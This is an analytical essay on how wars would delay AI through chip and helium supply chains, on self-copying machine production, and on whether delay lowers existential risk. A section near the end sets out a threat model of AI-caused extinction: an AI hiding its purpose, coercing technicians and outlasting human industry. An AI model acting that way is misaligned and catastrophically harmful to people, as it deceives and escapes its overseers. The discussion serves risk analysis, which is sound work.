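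The short delays near the end also depend on the contested assumption that AI will rapidly speed up AI research. If progress continues to need much more hardware, a late attack could delay AI by more than three years. Nobody has attacked a country's AI industry on this scale, so the model can't be tested against a real case. The model also isn't fully independent of the other critics, because Oscar Delaney, who wrote the critique of mutual sabotage with Wildeford, mentored its author.

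### Estimates for a war over Taiwan

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates of the damage from losing Taiwan's chip industry. By one estimate, other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. By the other, world microprocessor production would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years.

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things, namely chip technology and production volume. Rivals such as Samsung and Intel already make advanced chips, so one of them could match TSMC's technology within two years but still be far from matching its volume. A new plant takes several years to build, and its staff then have to learn how to make most of the chips on each disc work. This is difficult even with TSMC's help, and after a war many of the company's engineers might be dead or unable to leave.

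The 15-year estimate includes more of the supply chain. Taiwan also makes materials and parts that chip plants in other countries need, and replacing those supplies would take years. But plants outside Taiwan make a large share of the world's ordinary chips. Total production could fall to the level of the early 2000s only if shortages also stopped many of those plants and kept them closed long after people had begun to build replacements. A delay of several years for leading-edge chips seems more likely than either extreme, if the rest of the world economy keeps working.

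Such a war would hurt both sides, because China also relies on Taiwanese production for much of its compute and its own plants aren't yet competitive. The United States could still use the leading-edge plants on its own soil, and would almost certainly stop selling AI chips to China. If Taiwan's plants survived, the two governments might bargain over access to them in a peace settlement. The delay could then be short, and China might gain technology it can't buy today.

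### The Iran war as a test

The 2026 war with Iran has tested the chip industry's supplies of energy and helium without damaging any of its main plants. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In June, American and Iranian negotiators agreed to stop the fighting, but American strikes resumed on 8 July, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Qatar’s LNG exports hit highest level since start of US-Iran conflict*, 2026). The fighting mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium.

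Taiwan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and by April gas prices in Asia and Europe had risen by about 70%. Epoch AI nevertheless thought that even a long closure was unlikely to interrupt AI chip production. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 would have been about $3 billion at average industrial prices, or roughly 3% of its revenue. By 2026 its operating profit was more than half of its revenue, so it would remain profitable even if power prices rose tenfold.

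Helium is harder to replace. Chip plants use it to cool the silicon and to keep unwanted gases away. Taiwan was badly exposed because Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Early in the Iran war, South Korea reportedly had enough helium to last until June. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* warned that chipmakers could face worse trouble if the disruption outlasted such stocks.

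It did outlast them. Seven months into the war, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported that spot prices for helium had tripled and that suppliers were rationing customers. Iranian strikes had also damaged Qatar's main gas complex, which Qatar said would take at least three years to return to full operation. One of the three suppliers to Polar, an American chipmaker, was rationing its helium, but Polar still planned to double its capacity. A university laboratory was offered half the helium it had used the year before and had to decide which machines to give up.

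Chipmakers can outbid laboratories because helium is a small part of their costs. They use about a fifth of the world's supply, so the two thirds still available was more than three times what they needed. According to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), about 30% of supply was still cut off in November, and there was no substitute.

Qatar's gas exports had partly recovered by November, to about 40% of their prewar level, according to analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Insurance costs rise as Qatar’s LNG exports recover*. War-risk insurance for a ship entering the Gulf had risen from 0.25% of the ship's value to as much as 5%, or $12.5 million for a modern LNG tanker. The damage on land will last longer than the shipping problem, because the strikes knocked out 17% of Qatar's export capacity, according to the law firm Steptoe's *How The US-Iran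 War Is Shaping Qatar’s Future* (2026).

So far the Iran war supports Epoch AI's forecast that highly profitable chipmakers could get what they needed, but they did so by switching suppliers. American helium exports rose by 70%, and *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu 2026) describes a wider shift of Asian supply from Qatar to the United States. Switching helped protect Taiwan and South Korea from the effects of the Iran war, but it made them more vulnerable to a US-Russia war, which would cut off the American supply. A US-Russia war would also threaten LNG supplies, since the United States provided about a quarter of the world's LNG before the Iran war.

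A war could also reduce funding for AI. Epoch AI estimates that Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while total capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, so the loss of Gulf money alone would be manageable. Transformer expected the wider economic damage to matter most, because inflation could push up interest rates and make lenders more cautious. Even if every chip plant survived a nuclear war, investors might stop paying for new data centres, including in countries that had not been hit, and compute would then grow much more slowly.

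### Three nuclear wars compared

A regional war between India and Pakistan would leave nearly all of the AI supply chain intact. The main effects would be a recession, higher food prices and the loss of many Indian software and chip engineers. If these cut the growth of compute from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year for two years, compute would be about half of what it would otherwise have been. At the old growth rate, that is a delay of roughly nine months. A severe global famine or financial crisis could extend the delay to several years.

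A US-Russia war that spared East Asia would destroy or cut off much of the world's installed compute, because most large AI data centres are in the United States. The chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea would survive, but they would lose most of their customers and many of their designers. They would also lose American equipment and repairs, and Dutch lithography machines if the war spread through NATO. Both places import most of their fuel and much of their food, so a nuclear winter could force their governments to put other needs ahead of chipmaking.

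In a large war that included East Asia, the world would lose most of its compute and the chip plants that could replace it. New plants would need lithography machines, pure chemicals and reliable power, which other damaged industries would have to supply. Production of the most advanced chips would therefore probably return later than industry in general.

The following figures use the same formula as before. The losses and the years without production are assumptions chosen to show roughly how much the two large wars differ.

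| War | Compute lost | Years without production | Return to old level at 2.5-fold growth | Return at 1.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russia, East Asia spared | 80% | 3 | 5 years | 9 years |
| Large war including East Asia | 95% | 10 | 13 years | 21 years |

The slower rate seems more realistic after either war. If a fifth of the surviving chips also failed in each year without production, the slower recovery would take about 12 years in the first case and 30 in the second. Long before that, survivors could run AI on older kinds of chip, which are made in more places, although this would take more chips and more electricity. If an older chip did a tenth as much work for each unit of power, a training run would use ten times as much electricity.

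A US-Russia war that spared China could delay AI by less than the American losses suggest, and leave China in the lead. If China kept its 14% of world compute, it could reach the prewar world total in about two years at 2.5-fold growth a year, or in seven and a half at 1.3-fold. The faster growth would require China to make or import enough advanced chips, and it can't currently get enough without foreign suppliers.

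### When delay becomes prevention

If industry eventually recovered, a war would prevent advanced AI only if the rebuilt society never made advanced chips again. Lost skills could stop production of these chips for a time, but probably not permanently. If leading-edge plants stayed closed for 40 years, most of the people who knew how to run them would have retired or died. Model weights would also become unreadable unless someone kept copying them to new drives. However, engineers first went from the transistor to today's chips in about 80 years, without knowing what was possible. Their successors would have textbooks and old chips to study, so a society with working industry could probably do it again in less time.

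A smaller world economy could be a longer-lasting obstacle. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owner recovers the money by selling chips worldwide. If world output fell to a tenth of its present level and trade broke up into separate regions, perhaps no region would have enough customers to pay for one. People would then have to use older chips until their economies grew enough, and the delay would be permanent if growth stopped for good.

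People could also decide not to rebuild. Survivors might blame AI for the war, or the victors might ban large computing clusters and destroy any that rivals built. The ban would have to last through every later change of government, and a state that secretly broke it might gain a large advantage.

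## What a war would do to production that runs without people

Even after people had rebuilt chip plants and data centres, they would still have to mine the ore, repair the machines and lay the cables that AI relies on. Autonomous machine production would do all of this without people. Nobody has built such a system, and the effect of a war would depend on how close people had come to building one.

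### From automated factories to machines that copy themselves

An automated factory makes its product with few workers on the floor. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe an early example, a plant where the Japanese company FANUC planned to have robots build other robots. Although it counted as "unmanned", the plant would still have 100 supervisory staff and would get its metal and electricity from industries that employed many workers.

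In an automated supply chain, the mines, smelters, power stations and trucks that serve the factory also run without people. The chain can run until something breaks that the machines can't repair, but people may still have to build new plants and replace worn-out equipment. A self-copying system does that work too. It makes every part it contains, including the parts of the machines that make the parts.

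The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the mid-20th century that self-copying machines are logically possible. He described a robot that sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows a tape of instructions to assemble a second robot and copy the tape into it. A real system would also have to make the parts from rock.

### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers at a 1980 NASA summer study tried to design a factory that could run on the Moon without people. Their results appear in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982). Rockets would land a 100-ton "seed", whose robots would dig up soil, extract metals, cast and cut parts, and assemble them into more machines. The seed would use about 1.7 megawatts of power and make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough to copy itself.

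The team chose the 100 tons and the one year as plausible trial values, then checked them against rough estimates for each subsystem. The mass estimates totaled between 63 and 146 tons, so the design is only a proof of principle.

If each seed built only its own copy, one seed would become 512 in ten working years, including one for setup. If all the machines worked together on each new copy, there would be about 12,000, because every copy would start work sooner. Each working year takes two calendar years in the team's table, presumably because any place on the Moon is dark half the time.

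Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure in matter, energy and information, where information closure means control of the whole process. The system must also make enough of each part, fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, puts the requirement at nearly 100% for all three.

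Earlier studies of lunar factories that did not copy themselves had put closure at 90% to 96%. The remaining 4% to 10% would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team aimed higher, for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). It allotted 7 of the seed's 100 tons to a chip plant. That may have been reasonable for the chips of 1980, but today's most advanced lithography machines each weigh more than the entire seed.

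The last few per cent of closure are the hardest to reach. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of useful output. Between 2 and 14 kilograms gave more than 90% closure in materials. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed to use only 18 chemical elements, but 2,984 for one that used the 84 elements in American industry. Designers could therefore get much closer to closure by avoiding rare materials, but they would have to give up products that need those materials.

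Each machine that fills a gap may also need new parts of its own. If making each kind of part requires m new kinds on average, a system that starts with n kinds ends up with

N = n ÷ (1 − m)

With 1,000 initial kinds, the total is 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world economy already contains a closed set of machines, because people and machines make all of its machines, but Freitas and Gilbreath say the minimum size of such a set is unknown.

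### What happens when imports stop

A system that imports 4% of its mass can't simply run at 96% of its old speed once the imports stop. If every new machine needs a control chip, it can build new machines only until its stock of chips runs out. A system of mass M with a reserve S of imported parts, which make up a share v of each new machine, can grow to

M + S ÷ v

If it would otherwise double every year, its growth lasts log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S ÷ vM) years. The table applies this to a 100-ton system.

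| Imported share | Reserve of imported parts | Growth lasts | Final mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tons | 1.9 years | 380 tons |
| 4% | 28 tons | 3 years | 800 tons |
| 4% | 280 tons | 6.1 years | 7,100 tons |
| 1% | 28 tons | 4.9 years | 2,900 tons |

A reserve ten times as large would last only about three years longer, because a system that keeps doubling uses up parts faster every year. The calculation leaves out wear. If a fifth of the imported parts failed each year and there were no spares, about half the machines would still work after three years, but only if repair robots could strip the broken ones for parts.

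An operator who expected to lose imports could stop expanding production and save the reserve for repairs. In the 4% case with 28 tons in reserve, the original 100 tons of machinery contains 4 tons of imported parts. Replacing a fifth of them each year would take 0.8 tons, so the reserve would last 35 years if the parts didn't deteriorate in storage. Since vitamin parts are mostly small and light, stockpiling them is one of the cheaper ways to protect automated production.

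### Robots in late 2026

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in service in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000, or 59%, in China (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026). The United States installed 38,400, Japan 36,200, South Korea 30,200 and Germany 24,800 (ABC Color, *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo*, 2026). The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

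These numbers are small next to the human workforce. In November the International Federation of Robotics (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066, but even there employees outnumber robots by more than nine to one. An industrial robot in these counts is usually an arm that repeats a task such as welding or lifting, and it doesn't move between buildings to make repairs.

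Humanoid robots might eventually do that kind of work, because they could use tools and stairs made for people. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, as well as 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but Epoch AI warns that this growth started from a tiny and unusual base. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that manufacturers are under pressure to prove that humanoids are efficient in real workplaces.

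Even a factory that can run unattended needs technicians to clear jams, replace worn tools, trace wiring faults and install the next production line. Epoch AI's forecasts of robot production assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the plants. Today's robots therefore depend on an economy that people keep running, and the industry that makes them is nowhere near able to sustain and reproduce itself without human labor.

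### The argument for an industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued that this could change quickly. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots' factories copy themselves about once a year using existing kinds of machinery. Finally, microscopic machines build things almost atom by atom and copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a similar sequence, and the case for doubling times of a week, in a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

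The estimate for robot factories has the most data behind it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on US industry and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The idea is to ask how fast industry could expand if labour were free and its products went into building more industry. A simplified version is

g = ps − d

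where g is the growth rate, p is the value of goods that a dollar's worth of plant makes in a year, after paying for materials, s is the share of those goods that goes into new plant, and d is the share of plant that wears out. If p is 0.8, s is 1 and d is 0.1, growth is 0.7 a year and the system doubles in about twelve months. If half the output goes to other uses, doubling takes about 2.3 years. These inputs are invented, but they show why the answer depends on how much output a society is willing to reinvest.

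Binder's method is based on an economy in which people build and repair the factories and machinery. He can use it to estimate how much equipment industry needs, but he has to assume that robots could do all the remaining work and that their cost wouldn't slow growth much. Binder also presented his results on Forethought's podcast, so his estimate and the 2025 essay come from overlapping discussions.

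Materials and energy limit how long such growth could last. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* presents Binder's reply that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier. He is probably right that the ground holds enough metal, but extracting it fast enough is a separate problem. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, and doubling production every year would require mining to double every year too. Robots and AI planners could shorten the work, but finding ore and setting concrete would still take time.

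If production doubled every year, energy would become a limit within about a decade. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and ten doublings would raise that to about 20,000, roughly a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. By then, growth would have to slow or move into space. Production could still expand enormously before reaching that limit, since a tenfold rise would take only 3.3 doublings.

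Regulation could slow growth sooner by restricting land, pollution and the use of robots. Binder argues that output would still double roughly every year under heavy regulation, and that restraint would be unstable because a country that held back would fall behind its competitors. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have an advantage in this competition. But competition doesn't always lead governments to loosen their rules. They have kept costly rules on nuclear power for decades while rivals built more reactors.

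David Manheim, a reader of the essay, argued that its figure for AI-directed workers could also be too low if the best workers are many times better than average. That matters less on an assembly line, where the machines set the pace. Another reader asked why the speed at which living things reproduce should be an upper limit for machines, since engineers might improve on evolution. However, a fruit fly reproduces quickly in part because its food already contains complex molecules that it can't make. Its closure is low, so it may be a poor guide to machines that start with rock.

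### Three possible timings of a war

| When the war comes | What stops | What survives | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before autonomous production exists | Robot makers, their suppliers and most new investment | Existing robots, designs and AI models | Nearly all physical work |
| While it is partial | Plants that run out of parts they can't make | Automated plants, while spares last | Repairs and the missing parts |
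| After it can sustain itself | Damaged sites and the links between them | Any region that still has every essential process | None that production depends on |

### If the war comes before autonomous production

A war's effect on robot production, like its effect on chip production, would depend heavily on what happened to East Asia. China, Japan and South Korea installed about 70% of the world's new robots in 2025. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of those installed in China, nearly a third of the world total. If robots last about 12 years, keeping 5 million in service takes about 420,000 new ones a year, so a 30% fall in production would be enough to stop the number in use from growing.

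Less money would be available for automation too. A robot that costs $100,000 to install and saves $40,000 a year in wages pays for itself in two and a half years. If wages halved and power cuts kept the factory shut half the time, that would take ten years. Few firms would borrow for that long in a country that might soon be at war again.

Labour shortages, by contrast, encourage automation. The robotics federation expects ageing workforces to increase demand for robots in China, and some historical evidence also supports this. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu found that after the Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many Black farm workers out of flooded counties, landowners there mechanized more than those in similar counties. When the United States ended a programme for Mexican farm workers in 1964, Californian tomato growers quickly adopted a harvesting machine that already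 existed. Growers of asparagus and other crops without such a machine cut production instead.

In both cases, intact factories elsewhere could supply the machines. Asparagus growers are the better parallel for a country whose robot suppliers have been bombed, because a labour shortage does little to advance mechanization when nobody can buy the machines.

A nuclear war might not make labour scarce. If it destroyed 43% of industrial capacity and killed 20% of workers, each surviving worker would have about 29% less equipment, so employers would have less reason to replace workers with machines. Labour is more likely to become scarce where famine kills many people but leaves the factories standing, which could happen in countries that no weapon hits. Even there, factories would need customers and spare parts before they had a use for robots.

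Fallout decays quickly, which limits how long robots would have an advantage over people at contaminated sites. Its dose rate falls by about 90% for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is roughly a thousandth of what it was after one hour. Heavily contaminated areas could stay dangerous for much longer, particularly if weapons hit nuclear reactors. But radiation also damages electronics. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, it disabled robots on the reactor building's roof, and soldiers cleared much of the debris by hand.

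Military demand is the strongest force in favour of automation. Epoch AI finds that demand shocks such as mobilization for the Second World War and drone production in Ukraine multiplied growth rates by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. For four-legged robots, the same increase would cut the doubling time from ten months to between five and eight. Those increases depended on factories being able to get parts, so the effect would probably be largest before a nuclear exchange or in countries that stayed out of it. Armies also want drones and vehicles more than robots that repair pumps, though some motors, sensors and software can be used in both.

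AI could help survivors most by instructing people. A surviving model on modest hardware could talk an untrained worker through repairing a generator, much like the AI-directed human labour envisaged in the 2025 essay. This would replace some of the skill lost when engineers died, but it wouldn't supply missing parts such as bearings.

In countries hit by a large war, the loss of suppliers, money and power would probably outweigh the forces that favour automation. In an unbombed country with its own robot industry, automation could continue or even speed up, particularly if the country was rearming.

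### If production is partly automated

A war at this stage could reduce output more for each person or part lost. Freitas and Zachary report that a Japanese government study in the 1970s planned a factory with a crew of 10 in place of about 750 workers. If ten of the 750 workers died, the others could cover much of their work, but if the crew of ten died, the whole plant might stop, and few people elsewhere might know how to run it. However, a government could feed and protect ten specialists much more easily than 750 workers.

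Closure would also fall when trade stopped. Suppose the world's automated industries could together make 98% of their own parts, but factories in different regions made different parts. A region cut off from the others might make only 80% of what it needed. The imported share would rise from 2% to 20%, so the same reserve of parts would support a tenth as much new machinery.

The effect of a war would also depend on when it came within this stage. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models a lunar industry that starts with about 12 tons of equipment from Earth and takes about 20 years to reach full closure. People operate the machines remotely at first, and the machines later run on their own. A war in the tenth year would cut off parts and operators while the system still needed them. A similar programme on Earth would be less likely to fail completely, because surviving people nearby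 could make some of the missing parts.

People would still be necessary, mainly to make the few inputs that machines couldn't. A small workshop that produced seals or bearings could keep much larger automated plants running. If automation had already closed such workshops and their skills had disappeared, survivors might find it harder to restart production than they would today.

### If production can already sustain itself

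A self-sustaining system could recover quickly from heavy damage. If it doubled every year, it would regain its old size about 3.3 years after losing 90% of its machinery, or 6.6 years after losing 99%. Industry that relies on people could hardly grow that fast, because new workers take years to raise and train.

These recovery times assume that every essential process survives at some site and that the surviving sites can still reach one another. Suppose the system has 20 such processes, from purifying silicon to winding motors, and a war destroys 90% of sites at random. If each process runs at five sites, the chance that every process survives somewhere is about one in 57 million. With 50 sites for each, it rises to about 90%. An attacker would probably choose the rarest sites first, so the real chance could be lower. Salvaged parts might let the machines rebuild a lost process, but they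 could be unable to restart chip production if the chip plant itself needs chips to restart.

Damage also slows growth. In the earlier example with half of output reinvested, if shortages halved p, the doubling time would rise from 2.3 years to about seven. If p fell by four fifths, new plant would no longer replace what wore out, and the system would shrink. Production without people would therefore need its own version of economic viability.

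Famine wouldn't affect the machines, and in many places they would tolerate fallout better than people, but the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion (HEMP) could damage their electronics over a whole region. In a nuclear winter, smoke would reduce the output of solar panels for years. A system with underground spares, shielded controls and several sources of power would have the best chance of surviving. It could keep running without human survivors, though they might share its output if they controlled it.

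### How far AI depends on human industry

An AI system that outlasted humanity would need production that runs without people. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American essay by a RAND scientist about RAND's 2025 report on extinction risk from AI, lists four requirements for an AI system to cause human extinction. The system would have to pursue that goal, gain control of physical systems that could kill people, get people's help while hiding its purpose, and then keep operating without human support.

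No present system could meet the last requirement. Without people, power stations would stop as fuel deliveries and repairs ended. Even with electricity, the chips in data centres would fail over time. A nuclear war would threaten AI systems in much the same way, so an AI with long-term goals would have a reason to avoid one while it depended on human industry.

This dependence on human workers protects people less than it may seem to. An AI system might need only a few thousand of the world's eight billion people as technicians, and it could pay or coerce them. A system whose goals did not require it to keep running could also do enormous harm before its hardware failed. The protection shrinks further as machines learn to do more of the work without people.

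Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that severe disruption is not evidence of extinction, and that each step between the two needs its own case. Similarly, an AI system's control of factories doesn't show that it could run them after people were gone. In peacetime, a production system that made 99.9% of what it needed could seem to make everything, because the other 0.1% would keep arriving with ordinary deliveries. Engineers could find the gap by stopping all deliveries and human repairs for several years, long enough for the spare parts to run out.

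## Whether delay raises or lowers long-run existential risk

A nuclear war that stopped chip production would postpone the dangers of advanced AI along with its benefits. If people used the extra years to make AI safer, an existential catastrophe might be less likely than without the war. But the war would also kill researchers, break up alliances and perhaps bring harsher governments to power, and the survivors would have to manage AI under those conditions.

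In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Some people take the benefit of delay seriously because, if AI is that much more dangerous, a modest fall in AI risk could outweigh the direct existential risk from a war. However, Ord separately discusses how a great-power war could worsen other risks, and most of the disagreement is about that indirect harm.

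### More time and more caution

Researchers could use a delay to look for ways to make AI reliably do what people intend, or for kinds of AI that are easier to control. Governments could work out how to inspect AI projects and what to do about the ones that fail.

The value of a year of delay depends on what researchers have to work with. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research did little good before capable systems existed. It cites MIRI's theoretical work, which it says MIRI now regards as a failure, and a programme that computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2016, which it says most people now consider irrelevant to modern AI. If this is right, a year in which nobody can run a large model is worth much less than a year with one to study. Survivors of a war might be somewhere in between. They could examine saved models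 on modest hardware, which the early theorists couldn't do, but they would struggle to train new ones to test their ideas.

Delay could also make later progress more sudden. Suppose researchers doubled the efficiency of AI software every year for five years while nobody could make new chips. Once hardware returned to its old level, developers could do 32 times as much with it as before the war. They might then train a model far more capable than any that safety researchers had studied. The real jump would probably be smaller, because researchers would lack hardware for experiments.

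A catastrophe might also make people more careful. The two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. But after Hiroshima, the same two countries failed to agree on international control of atomic weapons and built tens of thousands of them. Survivors of a nuclear war would probably fear nuclear weapons most, and their caution might not extend to AI unless they thought AI had helped cause the war.

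### Lost cooperation and harsher politics

A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the same forum, considers Ord's estimate of nuclear extinction risk too high but argues that the post underrates the wider effects on civilization. A war that wrecked the present nuclear powers could end much of today's international cooperation. It could also lead to the release of other weapons, such as biological ones, and disrupt the defences against them. The commenter thinks some good features of liberal democracy arose partly by luck, so people rebuilding their institutions might not get them again.

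The philosopher Nick Beckstead has similarly argued that a catastrophe short of extinction could change the long-run future by interrupting a period of unusually good progress. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing future suffering, expects that catastrophes which raise the risk of war would speed up races towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and leave rivals less room for compromise.

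A government that had just fought a nuclear war would probably treat advanced AI as a weapon. It might move the work into secret laboratories where outside experts couldn't check it, and deploy a system with known faults because it expected the enemy to deploy its own first if it waited. It might also give its leading company most of the surviving chips. The war would then delay almost all other AI projects but might hardly delay the most advanced one, which would also be the most likely to be rushed.

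A nuclear war could reduce the total amount of safety research done before dangerous AI arrives, even if it delayed that arrival. Many safety researchers live in or near San Francisco and London, which could be targets in a large war. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and expect dangerous AI in five years, which gives them 5,000 person-years of work. If a war killed four fifths of them or forced them into other jobs, and delayed dangerous AI until 15 years from now, the remaining 200 would have only 3,000 person-years. They would need 25 years to match the original total. New recruits could make up some of the loss, but only if universities were still training them.

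A longer delay also allows more time for something else to go wrong. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, combines published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war and gets just under 1%. He also cites a range of 0.1% to 10% from the engineer Martin Hellman. At 1% a year, a 20-year delay brings an 18% chance of another nuclear war. If civilization had a 5% chance of never recovering from each war, the delay would add about 0.9 percentage points of existential risk. After a first war, the yearly probability could be lower because fewer weapons were left, or higher because the survivors still wanted revenge.

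Ruhl considers much of this unknowable at present. He asks whether liberal democracies would withstand a nuclear war better or worse than autocracies, and whether nuclear use would erode the norm against biological weapons or hasten the unsafe deployment of new technologies. Researchers can model these outcomes, but he thinks the results are fundamentally speculation.

### The case of India and Pakistan

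Participants in an online discussion considered whether a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed a billion people through its effects on the climate would make a good outcome from superintelligence more or less likely. One objected that others were drawing conclusions about risk too quickly from the delay alone, because an event large enough to cause a serious delay would probably change the odds much more in other ways. Another expected a war to divert money and attention from preventing asteroid impacts, pandemics and AI disasters, and to make frightened societies take more risks with new technology. He thought a complete halt to research would be less dangerous than research that continued without safeguards. Someone else replied that a permanent halt would be almost as bad as extinction, but he expected any halt to be temporary.

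The objection about delay is especially strong for a regional war. Such a war might delay AI by less than a year, but a famine could still cause mass migration and mistrust in countries far from the fighting. Global cooperation would then fall substantially.

One participant in the discussion suggested, as a rough estimate, that preventing nuclear war might raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Another calculated that if the chance of a nuclear war is one in five, and the chance that AI would otherwise go well is one in four, this estimate requires a war to have a 2% to 20% chance of ruining the good outcome. They agreed that preventing a war could instead raise existential risk. But if it is twice as likely to lower the risk as to raise it by the same amount, the expected benefit is still a third of what it would be if it were certain to lower the risk.

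### A break-even test

A short formula shows how much safer AI would have to become for a war to lower existential risk. Let a be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if there is no war. Let u be the chance that civilization never recovers from the war, and b the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe after a recovery. Without a war, the total risk is a. With one, it is

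u + (1 − u) × b

The war lowers the total only if

b < (a − u) ÷ (1 − u)

If a is 10% and u is 5%, b must be below 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. The recovered society would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half to offset the risk of no recovery. The table gives the break-even AI risk after the war.

| AI risk without a war | 1% chance of no recovery | 5% chance | 16% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
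| 5% | 4.0% | None is low enough | None is low enough |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | None is low enough |
| 20% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 40.5% |

Whether delay lowers long-run existential risk depends heavily on how dangerous AI is now, so much of the disagreement about delay comes from disagreement about AI. For someone who puts the current risk from AI at 50%, a small reduction after the war would be enough for delay to lower the overall risk, but for someone who puts it at 5%, even eliminating it might not be enough.

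Even if the existential risk from AI is 50% without a war, a war would lower the total risk only if it made AI safer, and it could make AI more dangerous. If hostile governments raced each other and AI risk rose to 60%, the total risk, including a 5% chance that civilization never recovers from the war, would be 62%.

The calculation uses the average value of b, so a few very bad outcomes can outweigh many good ones. Suppose the war is equally likely to make people careful, lowering AI risk from 10% to 2%, or reckless, raising it to 15%. The average is 8.5%. With a 5% chance of no recovery, total risk rises from 10% to about 13%.

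Choosing the best value for each input separately would also be a mistake. A small war is unlikely to end civilization permanently, but it would delay AI only slightly. A war that delayed AI by a century would have to do much more damage, which would make a failure to recover more likely. To pass the test, a war would have to be large enough to change how people build AI but leave intact most of what they need to build it well.

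### What the test leaves out

The formula doesn't count the people the war kills. If the war cut the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save an expected 80 million of today's 8 billion people. A war that killed two billion would kill 25 times as many. Anyone who called such a war an improvement would have to give great weight to people who don't exist yet.

It also leaves out other dangers during the delay. If n is the chance that one of them destroys humanity before AI arrives, the condition becomes

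b < 1 − (1 − a) ÷ ((1 − u) × (1 − n))

With a at 10% and u at 5%, an n of 1% lowers the limit on b from 5.3% to 4.3%. An n of 4%, roughly the middle estimate for natural disasters during a 3,700-year delay, lowers it to 1.3%. The limit would fall further if advanced AI could help prevent pandemics or other disasters, because the delay would postpone that help.

One omitted consideration favours delay. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that rapid progress in AI could upset nuclear deterrence, which has so far given states little reason to start a war. It suggests that, at first glance, a tenfold rise in the yearly risk might seem as likely as a tenfold fall. If the risk is now 1% a year, an even chance of 10% or 0.1% would raise the expected risk to about 5%. A world that avoids nuclear war now could therefore face a higher risk of one as AI advances, and slower progress might give governments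 time to adapt. But this argument is weaker when the delay is itself caused by a nuclear war.

### A model of lost industry

Denkenberger and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to quantify how losing industry would affect the long-run future. They compared preparing for such a loss with AI safety work by calculating how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar spent would save. To account for uncertainty, they gave each uncertain input a range of values and sampled up to 32,000 combinations.

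For preparation, the value of being ready one year sooner is roughly

p × L × m

where p is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, L is the share of long-term potential that it would destroy, and m is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. They calculated this for a loss of nearly all the world's industry and for a loss of a tenth of it, then added the two results.

The model was run with two sets of inputs. Most of the first set came from Denkenberger and a poll at a 2018 Effective Altruism conference in San Francisco. The second came from Anders Sandberg, a co-author who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

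| Average input | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing nearly all industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost as a result | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented by preparation | 40% | 3% |
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of industry | 3% | 0.4% |
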